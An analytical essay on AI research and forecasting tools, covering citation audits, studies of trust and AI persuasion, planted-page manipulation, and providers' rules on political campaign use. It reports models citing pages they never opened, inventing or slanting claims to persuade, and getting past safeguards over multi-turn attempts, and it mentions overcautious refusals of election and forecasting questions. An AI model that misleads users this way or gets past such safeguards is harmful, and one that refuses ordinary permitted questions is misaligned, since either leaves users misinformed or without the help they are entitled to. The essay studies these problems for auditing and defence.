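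The largest study of news answers, by the EBU and BBC, is now more than a year old. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants gave in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. The assistants had been asked to use material from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible, which may have caused some problems that ordinary users wouldn't see. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had a significant problem of any kind, down from 51% in an earlier round. The 2026 audits used different questions and judges, so they can't show whether that improvement has continued.

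### What can be traced in a forecast

None of these audits tested forecasts. A forecast's main claim is a probability, which usually doesn't appear in any source. If a system gives a retailer a 30% chance of filing for bankruptcy within a year, a reader can't confirm the 30% by opening a source.

A reader can still trace much of what went into an AI system's forecast. Suppose a system is estimating the chance that a retailer will go bankrupt within a year. Of 100 retailers with similar debts, 12 went bankrupt within a year, which gives a base rate of 12%. The company running the system can publish the list of retailers so that others can check the count. The system then finds that the retailer has missed an interest payment, and five runs produce estimates of 22%, 28%, 31%, 33% and 36%, which average 30%. The company can save the articles the system read, its instructions and all five results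 in the file that records the forecast, the model version and the time it was made.

No document explains why the missed payment should raise the chance from 12% to 30%. The change in odds implies that the system treated the missed payment as about three times as likely for a retailer that was going to fail as for one that wasn't. A reader can calculate that figure but has no source to check it against. The base rate also depends on a judgement about which retailers to use for comparison. The system's written explanation may not show how it reached the number, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards, just as it can add a citation after the answer.

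An auditor can test the explanation by removing evidence. If the system still averages 29% without the article about the missed payment, that article probably didn't matter much, however prominent it is in the explanation. The auditor should run each version several times, because results vary between runs. It also helps to remove every article that reports the same fact, since the system may otherwise get the fact from another article. The test only works while the company still has access to the same model version. It doesn't show whether 30% was a good estimate, which can only be judged from the company's record over many forecasts.

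### Checks for a buyer or auditor

A vendor's own figures are hard to compare with anyone else's, so a buyer should test the tool on the kind of work it will do.

1. **Get the definitions.** Ask whether the vendor counts partial support, whether uncited claims lower the score, and whether a claim passes if any page in the report supports it.

2. **Draw a sample.** Use your own difficult questions and the search depth you intend to pay for. With 100 claims, a measured recall of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, while with 10 claims it is about 30. Take a few claims from each of many reports, because errors within one report are often related.

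3. **Have people read the sources.** Two people should independently mark each citation as giving full, partial or no support, then calculate recall and precision. The annotators in the study by Hirsch and colleagues took about 10 minutes per sentence and earned $35 an hour. At that rate, two people could check 100 claims for about $1,200.

4. **Test the automatic checker.** Compare its verdicts with theirs. The one that Agnoli and colleagues used agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements and was usually too strict when it disagreed. A checker that is too lenient is worse, because it lets unsupported claims through.

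5. **Plant some words.** If the vendor lets you edit the retrieved passages, repeat Khan and Bhuyan's experiment on a few dozen claims. If it doesn't, ask the vendor to run the test and give you the inputs and outputs.

6. **Follow the most important claims to the end.** Look for paywalls, circular citations and pages that AI may have written. The toolkit that accompanies the EBU and BBC study also lists wrongly attributed syndicated articles, which can make one news agency's story look like several independent reports.

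7. **Ask to see what the tool deleted.** Read a sample of the dropped claims and count how many were caveats or evidence against the report's conclusion.

8. **Rerun some forecasts.** Ask for the saved evidence, the base rate and the model version, then remove the evidence that the explanation relies on most and see whether the probability changes.

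## What source tracing changes for readers and for persuaders

A buyer may spend days testing a tool's citations, but an ordinary reader spends a minute or two on an answer. The usual argument that traceable sources make a tool defensive depends partly on what those readers do:

1. A claim with a source is cheaper to check than a claim without one.
2. Some people check.
3. Checking exposes false claims more often than true ones.
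4. A requirement to give sources therefore hinders deceivers more than honest users.

### What a link saves a checker

A link lets a reader who doubts a claim go straight to its source. If a report says that a trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no benefit, the reader still needs time to read the trial, but doesn't first have to work out which trial the report meant.

A link doesn't mean that the system read the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports the share of cited links that several research systems opened while writing. Claude Opus 5.5 opened 0.2% to 2.3% of its links, depending on the set of questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1.1% to 3.5%. The systems may have relied on extracts in their search results, but a reader who follows a link may well land on a page that the system never opened.

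Links are also a poor sign that an answer is accurate, as the audit of health answers suggested. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no clear relationship between how often six chatbots cited sources and how accurate they were, although a sample of six is too small to rule one out.

A sourcing requirement also puts some honest people at a disadvantage. A tenant who has seen the damp in her building can't cite a publication about it. Speakers of some languages have fewer sources to cite. The six chatbots cited sources least often in Hindi (86%, compared with about 94% for the United States and Canada), and their Hindi answers were also less accurate.

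### How often readers open a source

In March 2025, 900 American adults let the Pew Research Center record their web browsing. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was an Overview, compared with 15% when there wasn't. They were also more likely to stop browsing after visiting a page with an Overview.

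The 1% figure may be slightly low. The researchers counted only the first three sources, and they collected the Overviews by rerunning the searches in April, when Google might have cited different pages.

People check references more when their task is to judge an answer, but still not often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12% of the time. Most systems still got satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5.

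In a larger experiment, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. They checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, where checking meant hovering over a citation number to see a web address. But 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once.

Readers sometimes click source links for reasons other than checking a claim. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses logs from Asta, an AI research assistant for scientists. The click rate on links averaged 5.5% for reports that an AI judge rated high quality and 3.8% for low-quality ones. People probably follow links when a report is useful to them and close the page when it isn't. To catch false claims, they would need to follow links more often in the reports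 they find less useful.

### What citations do to trust

Citations also affect the many readers who never open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links made people trust the answers more and more willing to share them. The increase was the same whether the links were valid or were broken or invented, and it was larger among people without a college degree.

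Ding and colleagues got a somewhat more encouraging result. Citations raised trust even when they were taken at random from other people's questions, but less than relevant citations did. When participants hovered over the random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations (7.55 and 7.73 on a ten-point scale). The two studies' results may differ because a link from someone else's question can be easier to spot than an invented link that looks right.

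On *Search Arena* (2025), a site where people compare answers from AI search systems, irrelevant citations made users favour an answer almost as much as supporting ones did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging research answers preferred fewer citations and penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. People used to reading research may therefore be better at checking citations than the general public.

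For readers who don't check sources, a sourcing requirement immediately makes all reports more believable, including deceptive ones with plausible links. The requirement can still favour the truth if someone else checks the sources.

### How a few checkers can protect many readers

Suppose one reader in a thousand checks a claim and tells the others what they found. If 3,000 people read the same report, the chance that at least one of them does this is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. If a chatbot instead writes a different answer for each person, a false claim in any one answer has a 0.1% chance of being exposed. Traceability therefore works much better for published reports than for private conversations.

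The warning also has to reach the other readers before they act. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of outside feedback. Participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was either always right or always wrong. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, a gap the researchers treat as no real difference.

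A checker who exposes one false claim can thus make readers more careful about other claims that nobody has checked. But the feedback in this experiment was immediate and certain. If a newspaper prints a correction three weeks later and the tool's owner disputes it, the correction will probably have less effect. It will have the least effect against an anonymous publisher, who can start again under another name.

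A failed citation check is also stronger evidence of deception when honest reports contain few citation errors. If 5% of citations fail in honest reports and 50% fail in deceptive ones, a citation is ten times as likely to fail in a deceptive report. If 40% fail in honest reports, which is close to what some audits of current tools found, it is only 1.25 times as likely. A company that fixes its own innocent citation errors therefore makes other people's deception easier to detect.

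Software could do much of the checking. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter argues that AI can improve public understanding mainly by making clerical work easier, such as tracing where claims come from, but that getting people to want accurate beliefs may be the larger task. A news site or browser could check claims automatically for every reader, so that nobody had to click. The check would need a link from each claim to a specific passage, which a good sourcing rule provides.

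### Persuading with many claims

Persuaders can produce claims much faster than people can check them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade each person to agree with a set position on one of 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

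The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

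As the number of claims rose, the share that were accurate fell. With the facts-and-evidence strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 with other strategies, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and his co-authors estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate.

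The false claims seem to be mostly a by-product. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. A rough calculation shows what this means for a sourcing rule. Removing the inaccurate 29.7% would take away about 6.6 claims. At 0.3 points each, the effect would fall by about 2 points, from 15.9 to 13.9, and the model could win some of that back by adding true claims. (The 0.3 figure is a correlation, so the real loss could be larger or smaller.)

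A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters. This advantage disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants barely noticed falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied.

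Annotators in one citation audit took ten minutes per claim. At that pace, checking 37 claims would take over six hours, while the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Capping the length of answers might therefore help readers more than adding another link, although it would also limit how much an honest user could learn.

These experiments probably overstate AI's effect on public opinion. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests that effects outside paid surveys can be small. Getting people to act may also work differently from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI conversations made people 19.7 percentage points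 more likely to sign a petition, but how much people learned correlated with changes in their attitudes, not their behaviour. A rule about factual claims may therefore do little to stop AI from persuading people to act.

### Misleading with true claims

The best evidence that a truth requirement hinders deceivers more than honest users comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. With no restriction on accuracy, the model raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. When the researchers told the model in another experiment to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0, which was not significantly different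 from the unrestricted result.

This supports the conclusion of the argument for sourcing, even though no reader checked anything. Instead, the instruction changed what the model wrote, and in about 15% of the conversations meant to promote a conspiracy theory, the model didn't argue for it. A provider could apply a similar restriction by having its tool drop unsupported claims before the user sees them.

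When the restricted model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its previous effect, mostly by using true facts in misleading ways. Misleading true claims are probably a better substitute for false ones in ordinary politics. Fact-checking rated 91% of the conspiracy theories false, so the model had few good facts to work with, while both sides of an argument about ventilation standards can cite real studies.

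A sourcing rule can't catch this because it tests claims one at a time. The trade association's leaflet would pass.

Even a rule against omissions would miss some slanted writing. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations the same six facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable. In one condition the model wrote a neutral summary, and in the other it wrote for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up for a product. The models rarely left out unfavourable facts to suit the goal. The largest shift in which facts they included was equivalent to about one fact in every eleven scenarios. But they tended to put favourable facts first and soften the others, for example by describing a maximum cost as "just $8,900".

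The researchers measured the text, not its effect on readers, so the slant may sometimes be harmless. Omission is easier in real research, where a tool chooses from hundreds of sources instead of six facts.

### Copied text and planted pages

Sourcing can fail when people copy a paragraph into a message, a speech or a slide and the links disappear. Bypassing it this way takes almost no skill or effort, and most people who do it mean no harm. The recipient may still hear that the text came from a tool that gives sources for everything, which makes it more credible even though the recipient has no way to check it. Li and Aral found that references make people more willing to share an answer, which suggests that well-sourced text may be shared more widely before it loses its links.

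Interested parties can also publish pages in the hope that AI systems will cite them. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes the legitimate version, generative engine optimization, which aims to make a source more visible in AI answers. A company might use it so that AI answers give its correct opening hours. Others can plant a page in the same way to give a false or slanted claim a source. A citation to that page will pass any check of whether the source supports the claim, because someone wrote the page to support it.

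The best-known case is the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) summarises it to explain why the model's makers filtered their Russian training data. A French government agency exposed the network in February 2024 as more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently to influence AI training data more than human readers. An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of responses.

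That rate presumably applies to questions about those stories, not to everyday use. A chatbot that repeats a story may not have cited the network, since it could have learned the story in training or found it elsewhere. If it cites one of the network's sites, a sourcing rule helps because a reader or an automatic filter can recognise the address.

Other measurements show how easily persuaders could get AI tools to cite their pages, but not how many persuaders do this. *User First Intelligence* reports an audit of Google's AI Overviews on questions about health, money and similar subjects. The Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even after accounting for the pages' position in the search results. Most of these AI-generated pages may have nothing to do with propaganda, but the result suggests that cheaply produced pages can compete for citations.

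*Synthetic Sources?* found that the citations of four AI search engines were concentrated on some sites (a Gini index of 0.68, where 0 means an equal spread and 1 means one site gets every citation). This makes it harder for a new site to get cited and makes heavily cited sites more attractive targets for persuaders, especially sites that accept text from the public.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

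**Showing the strongest contrary source.** A tool can run a separate search for the best evidence against its own conclusion and display that evidence as prominently as the conclusion. This directly counters selective reporting but requires another search. The closest evidence is from Costello and colleagues. After the unrestricted model had promoted a conspiracy theory, it told participants in a second conversation that it had misled them and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started.

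Showing a contrary source beside a slanted but accurate report is a weaker remedy, since there is no false claim to retract. It may also give a fringe view as much space as an established finding, so the tool should show how much of the evidence is on each side. It protects only people who read the tool's own page, because the trade association can leave the contrary source out of its leaflet.

If the provider can see that a customer has told the tool to argue for one side, the provider can tell readers. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings that AI may present information selectively, including one that named the side the AI had been told to argue for. The provider could also run the same evidence through the tool with neutral instructions, as in the *JANUS* experiment, and let readers compare the two versions.

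A source's rating would appear beside its link, so readers wouldn't have to open the link. Li and Aral tested something similar for whole answers by showing the percentage of users who had supposedly found an answer helpful. People trusted answers with low percentages less than answers with high ones, although the researchers had chosen the percentages at random. Ratings can therefore change what people trust even when they carry no information, so interested parties have a strong reason to influence them.

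Ratings are safest when they are based on a published record of errors and corrections. Blocking known offenders is simpler, and TildeOpen's developers did this when they excluded the Pravda network's sites from its training data. But a propagandist can get around a block by cheaply registering a new domain. Giving every new site a low rating would counter this, but it would also penalize new local newspapers.

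The provider can keep a public record that stores each published report at a permanent address, with its date, claims, sources and later corrections. Anyone who receives a copied paragraph could paste it into a search box and find the original. The search would have to match similar wording as well as exact text, because people edit what they copy. Finding no match would be a reason to doubt that the tool had produced the paragraph.

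The case for this remedy rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Since few people click on a link in front of them, few will search for a missing one. The main users would be journalists and fact-checkers, who could find the evidence a leaflet left out and attach a correction where later readers would see it. The record should cover only reports that users choose to publish, because a log of every question would reveal a reporter's investigation to the people being investigated. A persuader could then keep the full report private and circulate only the convenient parts, unless the provider's terms require customers to publish any report they quote in public.

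## Writing and enforcing a rule against political campaign use

A campaign can use an epistemic AI tool to find the true facts that hurt its opponent most, and tracing sources doesn't stop this. To prevent it, a provider can forbid political campaign use in its usage policy. But campaigns also use these tools to find out what is true, and a badly drafted rule can stop that too.

Four invented cases show how hard it is to draw the line:

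1. A candidate for a city council wants a review of the evidence on rent control before deciding what to propose.
2. A nurses' union wants a voter guide for its 40,000 members that compares the candidates' records on pay and staffing.
3. A party wants to send different versions of a message to pensioners, students and parents.
4. A think tank wants a file on a minister's votes, donors and broken promises, which it will give to the minister's opponents.

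### Banning an actor, a purpose or a technique

A rule can ban certain users, such as registered parties and campaigns. The provider can then check its customers against a public register without judging what they write. But the ban blocks a candidate's research as well as a party's messages, and it misses any union or think tank that isn't on the register. A campaign can also get around it by hiring an unregistered consultant.

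Meta came close to banning a category of actor in November 2023. BusinessLIVE's *Meta bars political advertisers from using generative AI ad tools* (2023) reports that the company barred political campaigns from using its new AI tools for making adverts, along with advertisers in fields such as housing, employment and credit. The bar also covered adverts on social issues, so a union could have fallen under it. Meta was well placed to apply such a rule because political advertisers already have to be authorised under its *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*.

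A rule that bans a purpose, such as getting someone elected or changing a law, applies to consultants as well as campaigns. But the provider then has to work out why a customer wants something, which is hard because a candidate's review of rent control and an attack leaflet about it may begin with the same question. Purposes are also easy to define too broadly. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned promoting any particular "political candidate, party, issue or position". Taken literally, that ruled out helping someone write to the local paper in support of a cycle lane.

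The third option is to ban specific techniques, such as impersonating a candidate, hiding who paid for a message or running fake accounts. Such a ban applies equally to every party, and a provider can sometimes recognise these techniques from the requests alone. But persuaders can switch to techniques the rule doesn't list, and the trade association's accurate but slanted leaflet uses none of the banned ones.

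Providers can combine the options. For example, OpenAI's current rule covers messages with a political purpose only when someone produces or distributes them at scale, so a campaign can still get help with a speech.

### What the rules allow in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting). A help page, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use the model to summarise research and polls for internal use, analyse data, and draft speeches that a person will deliver. They may not use it to produce campaign emails, social media posts or robocalls, run a chatbot for voters, or decide which voter should get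 which message. Tailored messages are banned even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. The rule applies to every user, including a volunteer with a personal account.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* no longer bans campaigning. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. The policy forbids fake personas, false information about candidates or voting, concealing who sponsored a political message, and mass automated calls that hide their artificial origin. It also forbids planting pages that misrepresent their origin or independence so that AI systems will draw on them, a tactic much like the Pravda network's.

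Google and Meta don't ban campaigning in their model policies. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids misleading claims about democratic processes and undisclosed impersonation when the aim is to deceive. Google may make exceptions where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers an open-weight model, forbids disinformation, impersonation, fake online engagement and passing off the model's output as human work, but has no separate clause on voting. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict what people use the model for.

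The table applies the published texts to the four cases, though a provider could decide a real case differently.

| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 4) | DeepSeek (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's policy research | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Union's voter guide | Unclear | Allowed if accurate and openly sponsored | Allowed if not deceptive | Allowed if not deceptive | Allowed |
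| Tailored messages to voter groups | Banned | Allowed if accurate and openly sponsored | Allowed if not deceptive | Allowed if not deceptive | Allowed |
| Think tank's opposition file | Allowed for public records, but not private information | Allowed unless meant to harass or harm the minister | Allowed unless it involves tracking someone without consent | Allowed if the think tank has a legal right to any private information | Allowed |

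It is unclear whether OpenAI's rule allows the union's guide, because advocacy under the rule can be "direct or implied". A table of three candidates' votes on nurses' pay doesn't include a voting recommendation, but most of the nurses who receive it will see which candidate the union prefers. The union's safest course is to research the votes with the tool and have its own staff write the guide. That would take some extra time, but the members would get the same information.

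The opposition file raises a different question under Anthropic's policy, which forbids compiling dossiers to "harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". The policy's example is doxxing, or publishing someone's private details, but if the minister lost her seat because of the file, that would also be a harm in the ordinary sense. The same part of the policy protects journalism that has no prohibited purpose, and doesn't mention think tanks. An accurate file on a minister's broken promises can damage her career while giving voters information they need, so anyone who builds an automated analyst of public records, like the one Forethought has sketched, should state in the tool's own rules whether such damage counts as prohibited harm.

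A rule can also fail to cover accurate forecasts used to discourage voting. Suppose an AI forecaster gives an incumbent a 97% chance of winning, and her campaign uses a model to send that forecast to her rival's supporters so that they won't bother to vote. OpenAI's ban on demobilisation covers this, but Anthropic forbids discouraging participation "through deception or intimidation", and a correct forecast involves neither.

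A trade association's leaflet opposing a new ventilation standard falls outside OpenAI's definition of campaigning because it isn't about a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. OpenAI's ban on lobbying may cover the leaflet, but its help page defines only campaigning. Industry lobbyists therefore have to guess what they may do, without the fairly detailed guidance that campaigns get.

A company that builds an epistemic AI tool on someone else's model has to follow the model provider's rules as well as its own. If it uses an OpenAI model, it can't offer tailored campaign messages, even if its own policy allows them. If it switches to another provider's model, the new provider may allow some customer uses that OpenAI prohibited, so the company's own policy should cover the uses it wants to prohibit.

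### How the rules changed from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI used to review applications before developers launched them. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register and relied on monitoring instead, according to the changelog in its usage policies. By March 2023 it had banned political campaigning and lobbying.

In January 2024, OpenAI said it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion, and that it would not allow applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more. Researchers now know more, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring a message to the individual added very little to its effect. OpenAI's stated reason is now that the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI. It still bans mass messaging but lists many ways campaigns may use its models internally.

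Anthropic changed its position more. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned campaigning and lobbying, but only in a list of prohibited uses for businesses. In 2024 the company extended the ban to everyone and widened it to cover advocacy on any political issue. Users complained that the blanket ban limited policy research, civic education and political writing, so *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a narrower rule. From September 2025, it restricted uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved targeting voters. The November 2026 text has no clause on voter targeting, though it still forbids violating people's privacy and manipulating them in ways that impair their decisions. The party's tailored messages would have broken Anthropic's rules in 2023 and 2024, and probably in 2025, but would now be acceptable if honest.

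Google and Meta have changed their policies much less. Google rewrote its policy in December 2024, but said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was not adding new policies or changing enforcement. It did add exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. The clauses on deception in Meta's 2023 *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* are nearly the same as those for Llama 4.

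All four companies thus ban some forms of deception but disagree mainly about honest persuasion on a large scale. OpenAI treats it as a risk in itself. The others leave it to voters and the law. They therefore don't have to judge what counts as campaigning, but their rules don't stop a campaign from sending voters large numbers of accurate, one-sided messages.

### What a provider can see

A provider can enforce its rule by having the model refuse requests, by monitoring accounts, by checking customers' identities and by closing accounts. Each method relies on different information.

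A model deciding whether to refuse a request usually sees only the conversation. Under OpenAI's rule, a candidate may ask for a three-minute speech to deliver in person, but not for the same words as a robocall. The model can't see how the text is used afterward, so a user who wants a robocall can ask for a speech instead.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as asking for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, which included creating campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. These scores may be partly because Anthropic's rule is easier to apply than a ban on all campaigning. A model can often detect that a request involves a lie about polling dates, but enforcing a full ban would also require it to recognise honest campaign work.

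The models did less well in simulated influence operations, where a user works towards a deceptive campaign over several turns. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times with Opus 4.7 would have about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94^10). Persistent users can therefore get past a safeguard that stops most single attempts, unless someone notices the repeated attempts. Refusals still make a large difference. In another test, Anthropic had its models try to run influence operations on their own, and the latest ones refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks.

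Refusals can also be much too broad. CoinGeek's *Got election queries for Gemini?* reports that in 2024 Google, "out of an abundance of caution", restricted the kinds of election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer. This affected any voter with such a question, while a campaign could get its answers elsewhere. Two OpenAI models declined political forecasting questions in the test by Wang and colleagues, which may be a milder example, since OpenAI's page on campaigning doesn't forbid forecasts.

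Monitoring lets a provider compare many conversations. A single request for a message to pensioners looks like ordinary writing help, but 5,000 requests in a week, each with a different voter's name and age, look like a mailing operation. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to find possible violations and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Google combines automated systems with human review, according to its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. But a provider can't see what a customer does with another company's model, so a campaign that splits its work between three providers looks smaller to each of them.

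Monitoring also gives the provider a record of its customers' work. This is awkward for an opposition party, whose questions could reveal its strategy months in advance. Under the terms of Meta's paid interface for developers, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, Meta retains and processes customers' content as needed to detect violations. Meta has no such record when people run Llama on their own computers, and its policy lists an email address where anyone can report misuse. A campaign that downloads the model therefore gets more privacy and less supervision than one that uses the paid interface.

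A provider can use identity checks to learn who is paying, but not what the customer is doing. The checks are essential for enforcing a ban on particular actors and useful for tracing the people behind a deceptive operation. Meta requires political advertisers in the US to complete an authorisation process and add a "paid for by" notice, and it keeps their adverts in a public library for seven years (Meta, 2026). An AI provider has no equivalent library, because most of what campaigns write with its model never appears on its platform. Customers are harder to identify when they use an intermediary, so OpenAI requires services that resell direct access to its models to get approval first.

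Closing an account punishes a violation that has already happened. The loss is small for someone with a $20 subscription who can sign up again under a colleague's name, although Anthropic forbids this. It is much larger for a company whose product depends on the account. Google can restrict a repeat offender's whole Google account, which may include years of email.

Mistaken account closures are especially harmful just before an election. OpenAI and Google both let users appeal, but a campaign that wins its appeal ten days later may have already missed the election. Meta blocks new political adverts in the final week of a US campaign because there may similarly be too little time to contest new claims. A provider of epistemic AI tools could promise to decide appeals within 24 hours during the last month of a campaign.

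### The same model through an app and a developer interface

A user who reaches a model through a developer interface, or API, may not get all the safeguards in the provider's own app. On Claude.ai, Anthropic adds instructions about political neutrality to every conversation. It also shows a banner directing users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information, when they ask about voter registration or polling places. Developers who connect to Claude through the API get whatever Anthropic has trained into the model, but have to supply their own instructions and banners.

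The banner only points people to voting information, so a developer can leave it out without making the model easier to misuse. Omitting the standard instructions may make misuse easier, because Anthropic lists them, along with extra monitoring, among the measures that further reduce election-related abuse once a model is in use.

The developer interface is also where a campaign would automate thousands of messages, so someone judging a provider's safeguards should run the same forbidden requests through both routes.

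### What providers have enforced so far

OpenAI's ban was easy to break in its first year. In August 2023, at the Washington Post's request, ChatGPT wrote a message encouraging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump and a case to persuade a city dweller in their twenties to vote for Joe Biden. After OpenAI restated its ban in January 2024, researchers at the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to generate personalised campaign adverts for a range of imaginary voters in about five minutes.

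Getting around the rule for a handful of adverts therefore took almost no effort. These tests don't show what would have happened to someone who wrote 50,000, since a monitoring system has little to detect in a few test messages. In 2023 OpenAI was already building a classifier to flag political use, as Futurism reported in a story about OpenAI stopping another company from advertising ChatGPT for political work.

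OpenAI acted more visibly in January 2024 against a bot that imitated Dean Phillips, a congressman who was challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. A political action committee supporting Phillips had hired a start-up called Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which answered voters' questions as Phillips but told them it was an AI. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account for breaking its rules against campaigning and impersonating someone without consent. Delphi took the bot down days before the New Hampshire primary.

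The Washington Post reported that the committee had already asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source models, so a substitute was apparently available. The bot went offline anyway because Delphi, which had other customers, didn't want to continue. The case suggests that a ban can work well against an intermediary with a business to protect, at least when the product is public and carries a candidate's name. An internal tool that wrote talking points for the same campaign would have been much harder to find.

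The providers' later reports are mostly about covert operations. In a June 2025 report on malicious uses of its models, OpenAI said it had banned accounts it linked to a Philippine marketing company that had used ChatGPT to write political comments in bulk for social media. Anthropic's first threat intelligence report, from March 2025, described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts for several clients and to decide which posts each account should like, share or ignore.

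Fake accounts like these break the rules of all four American companies, so the two cases are evidence that providers sometimes catch deception, but not that OpenAI enforces its wider ban on campaigns that send mass messages openly. The companies' 2026 election statements don't provide that evidence either. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) mentions restricting and terminating accounts but gives no numbers, and Anthropic's April update reports test results but not how many accounts were closed. Outsiders could judge the rules better if each provider published how many campaign accounts it closed, for which violations, and how many appeals succeeded.

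### What AI labels on adverts can reveal

Adverts leave more public evidence than account closures do. For the November 2026 midterms, Meta required advertisers to disclose in certain cases that they had used AI to create or alter a political advert, and it added this information to the advert and to its public library. From June it also labelled adverts that it detected had been made with other companies' AI tools. The library has more than 18 million US entries in which researchers can count labelled adverts.

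A count of adverts labelled as AI-made would miss any that the advertiser didn't disclose and Meta didn't detect. An unlabelled advert may not break a rule, because Meta requires disclosure only in certain cases. The count could also mix very different uses, from a generated background scene to an invented speech by an opponent.

OpenAI's ban covers images and video as well as text, so a campaign that used its tools to mass-produce adverts would break the rule. A label on a single advert can't show that a campaign did this, since the campaign may have used another company's model or made only that advert.

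Labels reveal even less about the use of AI forecasters and research assistants. People can look for signs of AI in a video, but they can't tell from a candidate's speech whether AI found its statistics or predicted which promise would be most popular. A campaign could use an epistemic AI tool every day without labelling any of its adverts, or label every advert when it had used AI only for the images. To find out how campaigns use epistemic tools, researchers would need surveys of campaign staff or aggregate data from the providers.

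### Does a ban favour rich campaigns?

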